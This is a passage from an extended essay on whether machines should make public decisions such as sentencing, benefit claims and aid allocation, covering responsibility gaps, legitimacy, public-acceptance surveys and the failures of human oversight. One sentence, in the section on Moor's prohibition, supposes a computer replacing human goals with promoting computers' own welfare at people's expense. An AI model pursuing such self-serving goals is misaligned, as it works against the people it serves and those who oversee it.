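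This is a good answer for a society that means to improve its courts. It gives the court a reason to hire more magistrates, and a court that buys a machine instead may lose the chance to do better later. But it does little for the defendant whose case comes up today, and if the court doesn't intend to give magistrates more time, the hope of improvement is an excuse. The argument from recognition then counts against the present system as well as the machine, and doesn't show which is worse.

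### If a machine could understand or feel

Several of these objections depend on what machines lack, so they might no longer apply if machines acquired it. The objection from right reasons would no longer apply to a machine that could see that a fact mattered morally and act on it. Alrawashdeh thinks computers will never be moral agents unless someone can build one that is conscious, feels pleasure and pain, and understands what it is to be human, which implies that such a computer might qualify. Greater accuracy alone would not answer these objections, but they do not rule out every possible machine.

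Even if a machine could bear the moral weight, Susienka writes, we would still have to ask whether to hand our responsibilities to an agent without the obligations that people have to one another. But it isn't clear why the machine could not acquire those obligations. A judge acquires a special duty to the defendants in her court only when she takes office. Perhaps a machine that really understood what a duty was could acquire one in the same way.

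A machine that understood grief perfectly but could never be tried would still fail Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's test of reciprocity. To pass, it would have to live under the law it applied and have something to lose, as a defendant does. Mercy as Tasioulas describes it would be harder still for a machine, because he thinks it expresses sympathy among those who share the human condition. A machine that could feel might be kind, but if it did not age or fall ill, it could not think "that might have been me" about most of what happens to people.

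A court would also have to find out whether the machine felt anything. Its conduct would be the main evidence, and a machine trained on human writing may talk like someone who feels even if it does not. Susienka warns that people already form attachments to chatbots and might be deceived into believing that these systems can reflect and recognise others.

A machine that could feel would raise a further question, which Moor deliberately left out by confining his argument to computers that are not persons. That limit allowed him to treat computers as tools. If a machine had become a person, we would have to ask whether it wanted to be a judge as well as whether it would be a good one for us.

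## Who answers for the decision and who sets its aims

A computer that is not a person can cause harm but cannot bear moral or legal responsibility for it. Moor wrote, "One cannot sue a computer". He thought people who fear that computers will dehumanise their lives should worry about this lack of responsibility rather than about incompetence or evil, which are not inherent in computers. If a program wrongly stops a woman's benefit and she loses her flat, some person has to answer for it, but it may be hard to say who. It may be just as hard to find out who set the program's aims.

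### The argument for a gap

A *responsibility gap* exists when a machine's decision causes harm and we cannot fairly blame any person for it. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) begins with how we assign blame for ordinary devices. If you burn down your house with a candle, it is your fault, but if the candle explodes, it is the manufacturer's. Matthias explains the difference by who has control of the device. Control passes from the maker to the user when the user knows what the device will do, whether from an operating manual or, for candles, from common knowledge.

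Learning machines disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and the building's manager can say that he never told it to do this.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. Suppose such a weapon bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. According to Johnson's *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014), Sparrow considered the programmers, the commanding officer and the weapon itself, and concluded that we could not justly hold any of them responsible. A more autonomous weapon can depart more freely from what its programmers predicted or encouraged.

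Put together, the two arguments run like this:

1. We can fairly hold people responsible for a harm only if they could foresee and control what caused it.
2. When a machine learns from experience, neither its makers nor its users can foresee and control everything it does.
3. Therefore neither its makers nor its users are responsible for some of the harm it does.
4. Nobody else is responsible either, because the machine cannot be and there are no other candidates.
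5. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the harm.
6. Where somebody must be able to answer for a harm, as with killing in war, it is wrong to use such a machine.

Only Sparrow argued for giving the machines up. Matthias thought that was unrealistic, so he wanted a moral and legal way to deal with the responsibility gap.

Matthias supported step 2 by describing how programmers had gradually lost control. In older expert systems, anyone could read the stored rules and correct them. A neural network stores what it has learnt as a large set of numerical weights, so people can find out what it has learnt only by testing it. A system that learns by trial and error while in use has to make mistakes to improve. Many programs, however, stop learning before anyone uses them, so a court or agency can at least test the exact version that will make the decisions.

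Even when a machine does keep learning, its owner may foresee more than Matthias allowed. He wrote that statistics are no help, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a particular lift will. But someone who knows the error rate can foresee the harm without knowing who the victim will be. In the example of the million benefit claims, a director who chose the stricter setting would know that it would flag about 9,900 honest people, so she could not tell any of them that the mistake was unforeseeable.

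The same applies to Matthias's example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant that it told more healthy people they had one. Matthias concluded that the programmer had done the best he could and was not to blame for the false alarms. He may be right, but the programmer chose that balance of errors, and a patient harmed by it can reasonably expect somebody to defend the choice.

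### Who could fill it

An agency can answer for its software as it answers for its staff. This reply denies step 4, the claim that no candidates for responsibility are left once we have excused the makers and users. It suits the way people build software, because there is seldom a single culprit when something goes wrong. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the person at fault is typically a designer, while the person whose action causes the harm is typically a user, so neither meets both of the usual conditions for blame. A welfare agency can meet both, because it chose the program and it stops the payments.

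An organisation feels no guilt, and if a court fines a public agency, the taxpayers pay. Its employees may also use the agency's responsibility to avoid their own. The philosopher John Ladd observed that one person's responsibility does not rule out other people's, so both the agency and its officials should be held responsible.

Some writers have suggested that the machine itself could be held responsible. Thomas Hellström argued that advanced robots could learn from praise and blame, so blaming them might deter them from doing harm. Johnson objects that Hellström's argument shows only that people will be inclined to treat robots *as if* they were responsible. That inclination can do damage because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people who have blamed the computer may see no need to investigate what the human beings did.

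The law can also make someone pay without blaming anyone. Under strict liability, a person who keeps a tiger must compensate anyone it mauls, even if the cage was good. Santoro and colleagues, whose work Johnson discusses, used such examples to deny step 1, since the examples show that we already hold people responsible for things they could not control. Strict liability is probably the most useful reply to the woman who lost her flat, because she needs money more urgently than she needs someone to be blamed. It also gives the agency a reason to buy a safer program.

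But strict liability determines only who pays, so step 1 may still be true of blame. For this reason, Nissenbaum wanted to keep accountability separate from compensation. An agency might treat compensation as a running cost and never find out why its program failed. People may also still be angry after the agency pays. Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, describes "retribution gaps", in which people strongly want to punish somebody for harm a machine caused, but no suitable person exists. They may then punish the wrong person, such as the clerk who signed the letter.

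Moor's reply is to deny step 3, which infers from the machine's unpredictability that its makers and users are not responsible. He held that the people who use the machine have a continuing duty to ask his two questions. The lift's manager could not have predicted the first long wait on the 34th floor, but if he receives complaints for a month and leaves the system on, he is responsible for later waits because he could have switched it off. Moor warned that economic incentives would discourage people from fulfilling this duty. A manager who looks for faults may have to pay to correct them.

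A gap in blame then remains only if an organisation tested a machine properly, watched it in use and had no warning of what it would do. We already accept harms like this when no machine is deciding. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm because he can hardly see and his signals take twenty minutes to arrive. Nobody blames him, and society bears the loss.

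Getting an explanation may be the harder problem. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, denies that AI creates a gap in culpability but finds gaps in accountability and in active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. In the benefits case, the woman might know whom to blame and still find nobody who could tell her why the program had selected her.

Johnson also rejects Matthias's choice between accepting a gap and giving up machines that we need. She argues that a gap would arise only if people decided to use machines they could neither understand nor control, and also decided to accept that nobody answered for those machines. The first decision does not commit anyone to the second. She worries that talk of an inevitable gap makes people comfortable with the idea and distracts them from designing machines that someone can answer for. This is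 a good reply to Matthias, but for a claimant who had no part in either decision, a gap that officials and suppliers chose is as bad as an unavoidable one.

### When a gap might be welcome

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not lead to a responsibility gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. The legal philosopher John Danaher went further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that we should sometimes welcome one. His argument concerns choices in which every option sacrifices something important. For example, a doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it must let one of them die. She may feel guilty for years, and the patient's family may never forgive her.

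Danaher described three ways people cope with tragic choices. They persuade themselves the choice was not really tragic, they pass it to somebody else, or they make it and live with the consequences. Passing it to another person only moves the burden. A machine would feel no guilt, so letting it choose could spare everyone that burden, provided we did not then look for a person to blame.

This is most convincing when the options are about equally bad, so that no human could have decided better. It does not excuse stopping an honest claimant's benefit, because there was a right answer and she did not get it. Even with the ventilator, somebody has to decide whether the machine should favour the younger patient or the one who arrived first. That is a tragic choice too, though it is probably easier to make for patients in general than for two people in front of you. The doctor's distress may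 also do some good, because it might lead her to keep asking the hospital for a second ventilator. A machine that allocated the only one would not put that pressure on the managers.

### Reasons that citizens can contest

Suppose a program decides every benefit claim correctly, and a minister has promised to resign if it ever fails. There is then no responsibility gap, but Danaher would still see a problem. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he used the word *algocracy* for government that relies on algorithms to make public decisions. He modelled his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's case against rule by experts. Someone may know better than I do what the law should be, Estlund argued, but it does not follow that he may rule over me. Danaher's argument has three steps:

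1. A public decision is legitimate only if the procedure behind it allows people to take part and to understand it.
2. Relying on complex algorithms makes it harder for people to do either.
3. Therefore relying on them threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, however accurate the decisions are.

A post on the Blog of the APA (2023) describes an applicant whose case a computer has decided. She probably cannot ask it for reasons, and the mathematics may be so complicated that even specialists cannot explain the result. Even if she gets an explanation, she cannot argue with the computer, and she may not know which person to petition. An applicant whom the program correctly refuses is in the same position, because she cannot check that the refusal was correct.

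Critics can answer that citizens already fail to understand much of what governments do. Few people could follow the models a central bank uses to set interest rates, yet hardly anyone thinks the bank therefore lacks authority. But economists outside the bank can read its reasons and attack them in public. The demand is more reasonable if it means that somebody acting for the citizen, such as a lawyer or a journalist, must be able to follow the reasons and contest them. A program that nobody can explain does not meet even this weaker demand.

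Meeting the test sometimes requires no loss of accuracy. A formula with only two inputs had matched COMPAS at predicting reoffending, so a court that wanted a risk score could have used that formula instead. Where an unintelligible program is much more accurate, choosing an intelligible one means more mistakes. Danaher doubted that we could either keep unintelligible algorithms out of government or adapt ourselves to them without losing other things we value. The demand for reasons should probably weigh most when the state coerces people, and much less when it plans rubbish collection routes.

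### The one prohibition

Moor proposed only one permanent prohibition, that computers should not decide our basic goals and values or the priorities among them. His examples of basic goals included human life and happiness, less suffering, and truth and understanding. We judge every other decision by these goals, and by definition there are no further goals by which to judge them. If a computer replaced them with the goal of promoting the welfare of computers at our expense, we could call this a mistake only by the goals it had replaced. Moor added that the prohibition would hardly restrict computers, because people rarely change their basic goals.

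Deborah Johnson replied, in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, that nobody can comply with this prohibition, because values are intertwined with computers' decisions. An example from her earlier work helps show what this might mean. *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2024) discusses an experiment in which Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker advertised jobs in science and technology on a social network. They designed the advertisement to be gender-neutral, but the network showed it to fewer women than men. The network auctioned each viewing, largely to the highest bidder. Companies with products to sell pay more to reach young women, so showing the job advertisement to women cost more.

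The program that auctioned advertising space favoured men when it showed job advertisements, although nobody had told it to. The auction determined how much equal access to news about jobs counted against the price of advertising. Johnson and Verdicchio insist that the bias came from the code together with what advertisers wanted and what people think is fair, not from the code alone. A ban on computers that choose their own values would not have covered this program.

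The example supports Johnson if Moor wanted to keep value choices out of computers' decisions. It does less damage to his position if he only wanted people to have the final say, because the network could look at who had seen the advertisement, decide that equal access mattered more, and change the auction. According to Tollon, Johnson has long held that machines only carry out functions and that people set the targets. If so, no machine chooses our goals, and the danger is that people will set a target without noticing what else it determines.

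### Who chooses the threshold

The benefits agency had to choose between a setting that caught more cheats and one that spared more honest claimants. Suppose the director does not want to choose and tells the program to use whichever setting costs the agency less. Each missed cheat costs the agency $4,000, and each honest person flagged costs it $100 in staff time. The flagged person also loses $600 through borrowing and late rent, but the agency's accounts do not include that loss.

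| What the program counts for each honest person flagged | Total cost, first setting | Total cost, stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's $100 | $6.95 million | $12.99 million |
| The agency's $100 and the claimant's $600 | $36.65 million | $18.93 million |

If the program counts only the agency's costs, it picks the first setting and flags 49,500 honest people. If it also counts the claimants' losses, it picks the stricter setting and flags 9,900. The result depends on whose losses the director told it to count, though she may think she has given it a purely technical task.

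The agency chose the basic goals, which were to catch cheats and spare honest people. But the program ranked them, and Moor's prohibition covers priorities as well as goals. By his own wording, a person should make this choice. Any program that sorts people and sometimes makes mistakes needs a similar ranking, so the prohibition restricts computers much more than Moor thought.

Johnson is right that the agency cannot avoid the ranking, because the cheapest setting and the supplier's default each imply one. But people can make this choice separately and leave the rest to the program. The minister could announce that missing one cheat is six times as bad as flagging one honest person, and the program could then find the setting that does least harm by that standard. Citizens could object if they thought six was too high or too low.

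Her claim is stronger for value judgements that nobody can express as a number, such as whether a claimant who forgot to report two days' work is a cheat. A program trained on old cases will follow whatever the investigators did, even if they pursued people from one housing estate more harshly than people from another. Once somebody notices this, people can decide what the rule should be. But nobody can list all such questions in advance, least of all for a language model that decides whether a claimant had "good cause" to miss an appointment. An agency therefore can't fully comply with Moor's prohibition before it installs the program. It has to keep looking for value choices the program is making and give them back to people.

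### What a proposal must name

Before anyone approves a proposal to hand over a decision, it should name a person or an office for each of these roles:

1. **Who sets the aim.** In the benefits case, this is whoever decides what counts as cheating and how many honest people the agency may flag to catch one more cheat. The supplier should not do this, because claimants have no way to question it or vote it out.
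2. **Who can change the aim.** This person must be able to alter the setting or stop the program, and must receive the figures that would show when to do so. If the contract requires the supplier's consent for every change, the supplier has the real power.
3. **Who answers to the person harmed.** Johnson quotes the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defined accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to others, who can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. The woman who lost her flat, or someone acting for her, must be among those who can ask. Whoever answers her needs the records of her case and the power to restore her benefit.

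One official could set the aim, adjust the program and answer claimants' letters. If these roles are split between a minister, a contractor and a clerk, the problem of many hands returns, because the clerk can't explain the decision, only apologise for it. Whoever answers to the claimant must therefore be able to demand an explanation from the other two.

These people can be named even where nobody can check each of the machine's decisions. Matthias pointed out that the lung cancer program was meant for places with no senior pathologist, so it made no sense to insist that an expert confirm each diagnosis. But a health ministry could still name the official who approved the program's balance between false alarms and missed cancers, and a healthy patient wrongly diagnosed with cancer would know whom to complain to.

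## What the people affected would accept

A claimant who knows whom to complain to may still not want a program to decide her case. A better program might change her mind if she expects mistakes, but it won't if she thinks a person owes her the decision. An agency that hears only that claimants dislike its program cannot tell which objection they have. To separate the two, researchers often describe a machine that performs well and see who still objects.

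### Jason's operation

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) tested this in a series of online experiments. In one story, a car hits a child called Jason, who will probably be paralysed unless he has an operation that carries a 5% risk of killing him. Nobody can reach his parents, so either a doctor or a computer decides, and chooses to operate. In the version where Jason dies, participants rated how acceptable it was for the doctor to decide at 2.81 out of 5, and for the computer at 1.91. In the version where he recovers, the ratings were 3.43 and 2.71.

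People objected to the computer even when its decision turned out well, but this doesn't show that they objected on principle. They may have thought that the hospital took a reckless risk by trusting a computer and got lucky. Bigman and Gray addressed this in another experiment by telling participants how often each decider succeeded. When the doctor and the computer both succeeded 75% of the time, only 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer succeeded 95% of the time, 72% chose it.

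Nearly everyone preferred a person at equal accuracy, but most gave up that preference to avoid 20 more failures in every 100 cases. The 28% who still chose the doctor may have objected on principle, though some may not have believed the figure.

The computer's advantage stopped mattering when each participant saw only one decider. A computer with a 95% success rate then seemed no more acceptable than one with 75%, and the same was true of the doctor. All the participants had read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, so they could tell that 95% was unusually good. Bigman and Gray attribute this to people noticing the difference more when they have to choose between two deciders. A hospital should therefore not expect announcing its program's success rate to reassure patients, even if it also quotes the doctors' average.

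Participants also thought the computers could hardly feel anything and were worse at thinking than people. These beliefs statistically accounted for much of the gap in acceptability. But when Bigman and Gray gave the computer an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, participants found it no more acceptable. It was more acceptable as an adviser. Out of 100 participants, 4 wanted the computer to decide, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and 64 wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's advice.

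### A hundred uses of AI

Those experiments predate ChatGPT and rely on a few dramatic stories. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 American adults about 100 uses of AI. The sample matched the population by sex, age and political affiliation. Each person considered 12 uses, so about 70 people rated each one. Participants ticked whichever of five descriptions they thought applied to a use, then rated it from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral.

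| Use of AI | Score | Risky | Beneficial | Dishonest | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal sentences, without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 20% | 39% | 50% | 62% |
| Hiring, without human review | 2.73 | 64% | 45% | 27% | 51% | 68% |
| University admissions | 2.90 | 55% | 47% | 42% | 48% | 63% |
| Driving a car with no human on board | 3.43 | 94% | 35% | 3% | 28% | 38% |
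| Eligibility for government benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 51% | 21% | 20% | 60% |
| Replacing a worker because the AI is more efficient | 3.68 | 35% | 63% | 21% | 40% | 44% |

All six scores are below neutral, including the one for replacing a worker, even though people were told that the AI did the job more efficiently. The wording of the questions may explain some of the differences between scores. The questions about sentencing and hiring ruled out human review, but the one about benefits did not, so some people may have imagined a clerk checking the result.

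Almost everyone called the driverless car risky, yet they found it more acceptable than hiring by AI, which far fewer people thought was risky. To see how much each concern mattered, Eriksson and colleagues fitted equations that predict a use's average score from the share of people who ticked each description. For uses by organisations, the equation is:

score = 5.92 − 1.64R + 1.05B − 2.27D − 2.62U − 0.99A

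R, B, D and U are the shares of people, from 0 to 1, who called the use risky, beneficial, dishonest and unnatural, and A is the share who said it reduces accountability. For hiring, the equation gives 2.72, almost exactly the real score. If nobody thought hiring by AI was risky, the prediction would rise to 3.77, still below the neutral score of 4. To reach 4, the share who saw a benefit would also have to rise from 45% to about 67%. A separate equation for personal uses covers driving, and its prediction would rise from 3.35 to 4.33 if nobody thought driving by AI was risky.

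This suggests that the objection to driverless cars is mostly about competence and would fade if the cars proved safe. People would probably still complain that a hiring program that made no mistakes was unnatural and that nobody answered for it. But the equations only describe how opinions differ from one use to another, and nobody has built a hiring program without risks and asked people again.

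The five descriptions together predicted 91.4% of the variation in average scores, while risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%. The 91.4% figure may be too high, because someone who dislikes a use may tick every bad description. Eriksson and colleagues checked for this by averaging the views of people who accepted a use with those of people who rejected it. The descriptions then predicted 46.6% of the variation, which is still substantial.

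### When the machine does the job better

*Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a 2025 study in which Simon Friis and James Riley surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations to see whether better performance would change people's minds about automation. Each person rated a sample of occupations twice, first assuming AI as it was and then assuming AI that did the job better than people at a lower cost. The public supported automating 30% of occupations in the first case and 58% in the second.

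Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the belief that using AI for something is wrong whatever the benefits. Search Engine Journal reports that only about 12% of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and athletes, met strong moral resistance however well AI could do the work. Machines have long been faster than sprinters, but people watch a race to see what a human can do, so a faster machine is no substitute.

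The study probably shows the direction of the change better than its size. People who are asked the same question again about a better machine may feel invited to change their answer. The imagined AI was also cheaper, so the rise does not measure the effect of accuracy alone. An occupation also involves many different decisions, and someone who would never let a machine comfort a crying child might happily let it draw up the nursery's staff rota.

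Another way to find objections from principle is to ask people whether evidence would change their minds. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial. We should expect this from anyone with an objection from principle, whether the principle is good or bad. Someone who refuses to sell her vote at any price is also unmoved by the benefits, and she may have thought about it carefully. Marginal Revolution's blog post about the same research, *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), is therefore too quick to treat this response as a sign that people are feeling and not thinking. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) similarly found that people who reasoned from rules were more likely to reject a use of AI.

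### Workers and their own jobs

People may also object because a machine threatens their income. This objection gets stronger as the machine improves, so researchers looking for resistance to highly capable AI could easily mistake it for an objection of principle. In *What is Work For?* (2026), 40% of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, against 29% of manual and service workers. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) reports that 30% of those who admitted sabotage gave fear of losing their job as their main reason. This problem affects Friis and Riley's results less, because most people were rating jobs other than their own.

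A worker's fear for his job is serious, but it has little to do with whether a machine should decide someone else's case. When a professional body defends human judgement, we should ask whether its members' clients agree.

Many workers want to hand over part of their work. Shao and colleagues at Stanford asked 1,500 American workers about the tasks in their own jobs for *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025). The most common reason for wanting to automate a task, given in 69% of responses, was to free up time for more valuable work. When workers described how they imagined using AI in their daily work, 28% expressed fears or other negative feelings. Some people in creative work welcomed help with repetitive tasks but refused to let AI produce the content. In 47 of the 104 occupations studied, workers most often wanted an equal partnership between person and machine.

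This survey is good evidence about which tasks people find tedious, but weaker evidence about delegating decisions, because the person who does a task may not be the one who suffers when it goes wrong. A caseworker might gladly give up checking claims, but the claimants have more to lose from a wrong decision.

### How the machine reasons, and what it is asked to do

Weizenbaum complained that computers decide on bases no human being should accept. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether people mind an unfamiliar way of reasoning when it makes no difference to accuracy. They asked 150 Americans to choose between three equally accurate kinds of AI:

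- one that cannot accurately explain how it reached its decision;
- one that explains itself accurately but reasons in a way that can feel foreign;
- one that explains itself accurately and reasons like a thoughtful, informed person.

A statistically significant majority preferred the human-like AI in 5 of 16 areas, including advice on moral dilemmas, allocation of medical resources, bail eligibility and military targeting. People were most likely to have no preference when the AI was predicting the weather or scheduling meetings. For kidney transplants and driverless cars, they ranked a human-like AI that nobody could modify above a foreign one that people could modify, provided both were easy to understand.

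The sample was small, and "thoughtful" is a more attractive word than "foreign". The options also didn't include a human decider, so the results don't show that anyone would accept a machine for bail. But they suggest that some people who dislike machine decisions care about how the machine reasons. If so, a court could partly meet their objection by choosing a different program.

Acceptance also depends on the machine's role. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes making a moral decision from checking that others comply with it. For example, if a clothing company has promised not to buy from factories that use forced labour, somebody has to check its suppliers' records. Across five studies, consumers rated AI more highly than people for this kind of checking, because they thought it had no ulterior motives. A human inspector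 might take a bribe or want to please the sales department.

This preference is reasonable, but a program without motives of its own may still serve someone else's. The company could set it to ignore subcontractors, where the forced labour is most likely to be. Compliance can also require judgement, for instance when a worker is free to leave but owes the factory more than she earns in a year. Calling a job compliance may make people more willing to accept a machine, but it doesn't remove the hard decisions.

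### What attitudes can prove

Surveys can't show that a machine is the right one to decide. Even if most patients preferred a surgeon with a familiar accent, a hospital would be wrong to choose its surgeons that way. The people of Flint demanded that humans make the decisions about water pipes, and after they got their way, the city found fewer of the bad pipes.

People's attitudes matter more to consent and legitimacy than to whether a machine's decisions are correct. A patient can refuse to let a machine choose his treatment without proving that the machine is unreliable. A court depends on people obeying its rulings, so it has a problem if most people regard them as illegitimate, even if the rulings are correct. But public acceptance is not the same as consent from the person whose case is being decided. Most people who rate sentencing by machine will never be sentenced, and an average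 rating can hide a minority who have good reason to fear either the machine or the judge.

Opinions may also change as people get used to AI. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI were somewhat more accepting of it, with a correlation of 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match. People who had experienced a particular use also tended to be more accepting of that use, even when an organisation had introduced it and they may have had no choice. But the survey took place only once, so it cannot show whether experience made people more accepting or accepting people sought out more experience. People can also become resigned to what is familiar, and a rating scale may not distinguish resignation from approval.

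People can end up using AI that they say they will refuse. Built In's *Why Are Employees Pushing Back on Workplace AI?* cites a Gallup finding that 64% of American adults plan to avoid AI for as long as possible. Yet customer service with no human involved was one of the uses that Eriksson's participants had met most often. Someone who rings her bank and gets a machine has used it without agreeing to. People can also want AI and make little use of it. Among Shao's workers, the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of recorded use of a language model.

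Other people's opinions affect use too. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers to sort images using AI recommendations. They followed the recommendations less often when the person evaluating them could see this, and their work suffered. But some stated objections do predict behaviour. Marginal Revolution reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in how strongly people moralised AI, roughly the gap between an average person and someone in the top sixth, predicted a 42% drop in actual use.

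An agency that wants to know what its claimants would accept should therefore ask them to choose between a caseworker and a program, giving the error rate of each. Suppose its caseworkers wrongly flag 3 in every 100 honest claimants. It could offer one group a program that also wrongly flags 3, and another group a program that wrongly flags only 1. The share of the first group who choose the caseworker shows how many prefer a person for reasons other than accuracy. The share of the second group who do so shows how many would accept two more wrongful flags per 100 honest claimants to have a person decide. The agency should report separately the answers of people it has wrongly flagged before, because they have experienced the consequences of such a mistake.

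## Keeping a person in the decision, and how that fails

Most participants in one of Bigman and Gray's experiments wanted a doctor to decide with a computer's advice, and governments like this compromise too. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for a person to oversee the algorithms governments use. He argued that they all assume people can oversee these algorithms, and that most of the evidence suggests they can't.

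### Five arrangements

There are at least five arrangements between a machine that decides everything and no machine at all.

| Arrangement | What the person does | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Decides each case, using the machine's output as one piece of evidence | Follows the output when it is wrong, or ignores it when it is right |
| Approval of each case | Confirms or rejects the decision that the machine proposes | Confirms nearly everything |
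| Review on request | Looks at a case again after someone complains | The people harmed don't complain, or wait too long for an answer |
| Sampling audit | Checks past decisions chosen at random | Finds mistakes, but nobody corrects the rest |
| One-way rule | Makes all decisions of one kind, such as refusals | The machine's selection settles the result anyway |

Advice and approval differ mainly in where the person starts. A caseworker taking advice from a program can read the file and form a view before looking at the program's answer, while one approving cases starts from the answer and has to find a reason to reject it. Advice easily turns into approval, because reading the answer first is quicker.

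Review on request and sampling audits are forms of replacement, since the machine's decision takes effect before anyone looks at it. Review on request also happens only if the person harmed asks for it. Green points out that many people don't know they can ask or don't have the means to, and that the harm may be done before they get an answer. For example, a woman could lose her flat months before she wins her case.

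An audit can find mistakes even when nobody complains. Suppose a program refuses 10,000 claims a month and 800 of the refusals are wrong. An auditor who reviews 200 randomly chosen refusals will find about 16 mistakes, which is enough to show that the program has a problem. But the audit won't help the other roughly 784 people who were wrongly refused unless the agency reviews their claims too.

A one-way rule requires a person to review the decisions where a mistake would do most harm. For example, a program might be free to approve benefit claims but have to send every possible refusal to a caseworker. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes such a rule for humanitarian aid. AllotNet is a small model designed to learn from people's judgements about who should get help first, and then to rank households. It may build a queue for people to review but "may not reject anyone on its own". A person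 sets the weights given to different criteria, can veto the result and can find out why a household ranks where it does. Nowak has so far trained the model only on an invented population, so nobody knows how reviewers would treat a real queue.

The rule gives less protection when there isn't enough for everyone. If an aid office can help 1,000 households and 5,000 are in the queue, the family in 4,000th place gets nothing, although no machine has rejected it and perhaps no person has read its file. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that ranked households using mobile phone data and missed 53% of the eligible ones in its rural evaluation. The government's alternative of selecting people by area would have missed 55% to 67%, so these errors are not a reason to give up the ranking. But a reviewer who looks only at the top of such a list won't discover whom it leaves out, so some of the files under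 review should come from the bottom.

### Whether two heads are better

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments that had measured how well people and machines performed separately and together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the person or the machine alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was small, at 0.23 standard deviations, and appeared in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as officials usually do when they grant or refuse something.

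They discuss one set of experiments in which the AI was equally accurate at two tasks but people were not:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People were worse than the AI at spotting fake reviews, and giving them the final say made the results less accurate than the AI's alone. People were better than the AI at identifying birds, and with its help they did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across 106 experiments. Combining people with AI improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better alone, and reduced it by 0.54 where the AI was better. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves.

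This weakens the case for human review, because an office usually buys a program that does better than its staff. If its caseworkers were like the people judging hotel reviews, giving them the final say would add four mistakes in every 100 cases. Someone who thinks claimants are owed a human decision may accept those extra mistakes, but the claimants should know about them.

Generative AI does not seem to have changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each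 stage.

The 2026 analysis suggests that people and AI do better when each handles a different part of the task. In a benefits office, the program could compare records while the caseworker finds out why some don't match. Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger improvements over people alone, although the 2024 analysis found no clear effect. These are only correlations, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

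Averages may also undervalue a reviewer whose job is to catch rare exceptions, such as Meehl's man with the broken leg. If a reviewer adds nothing in 999 cases and prevents a catastrophe in the thousandth, an experiment with 50 ordinary cases will probably show no benefit. But a reviewer who has agreed with the machine 999 times may no longer look carefully at the next case.

### Too much trust and too little

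Psychologists call the tendency to defer to a machine *automation bias*. It can lead people to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. Green cites a study of London police who used live facial recognition and believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were.

In several places in the United States, judges have often overridden a risk-scoring program's recommendations to release defendants, and more people have stayed in jail as a result. The judges' discretion was supposed to protect defendants from bias in the program, but judges have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

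Training helps a little, but automation bias persists even after people are told to check the machine's work. In some of the experiments Green reviewed, explanations made people trust wrong answers more. In simulated cases, judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk score. A judge may therefore reject a particular score and still give risk more weight because of it.

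How far people defer to a machine also depends on who is watching. The remote workers in Almog's study deferred less when they were watched, but a caseworker whose manager treats every disagreement with the program as an error will probably learn to agree with it.

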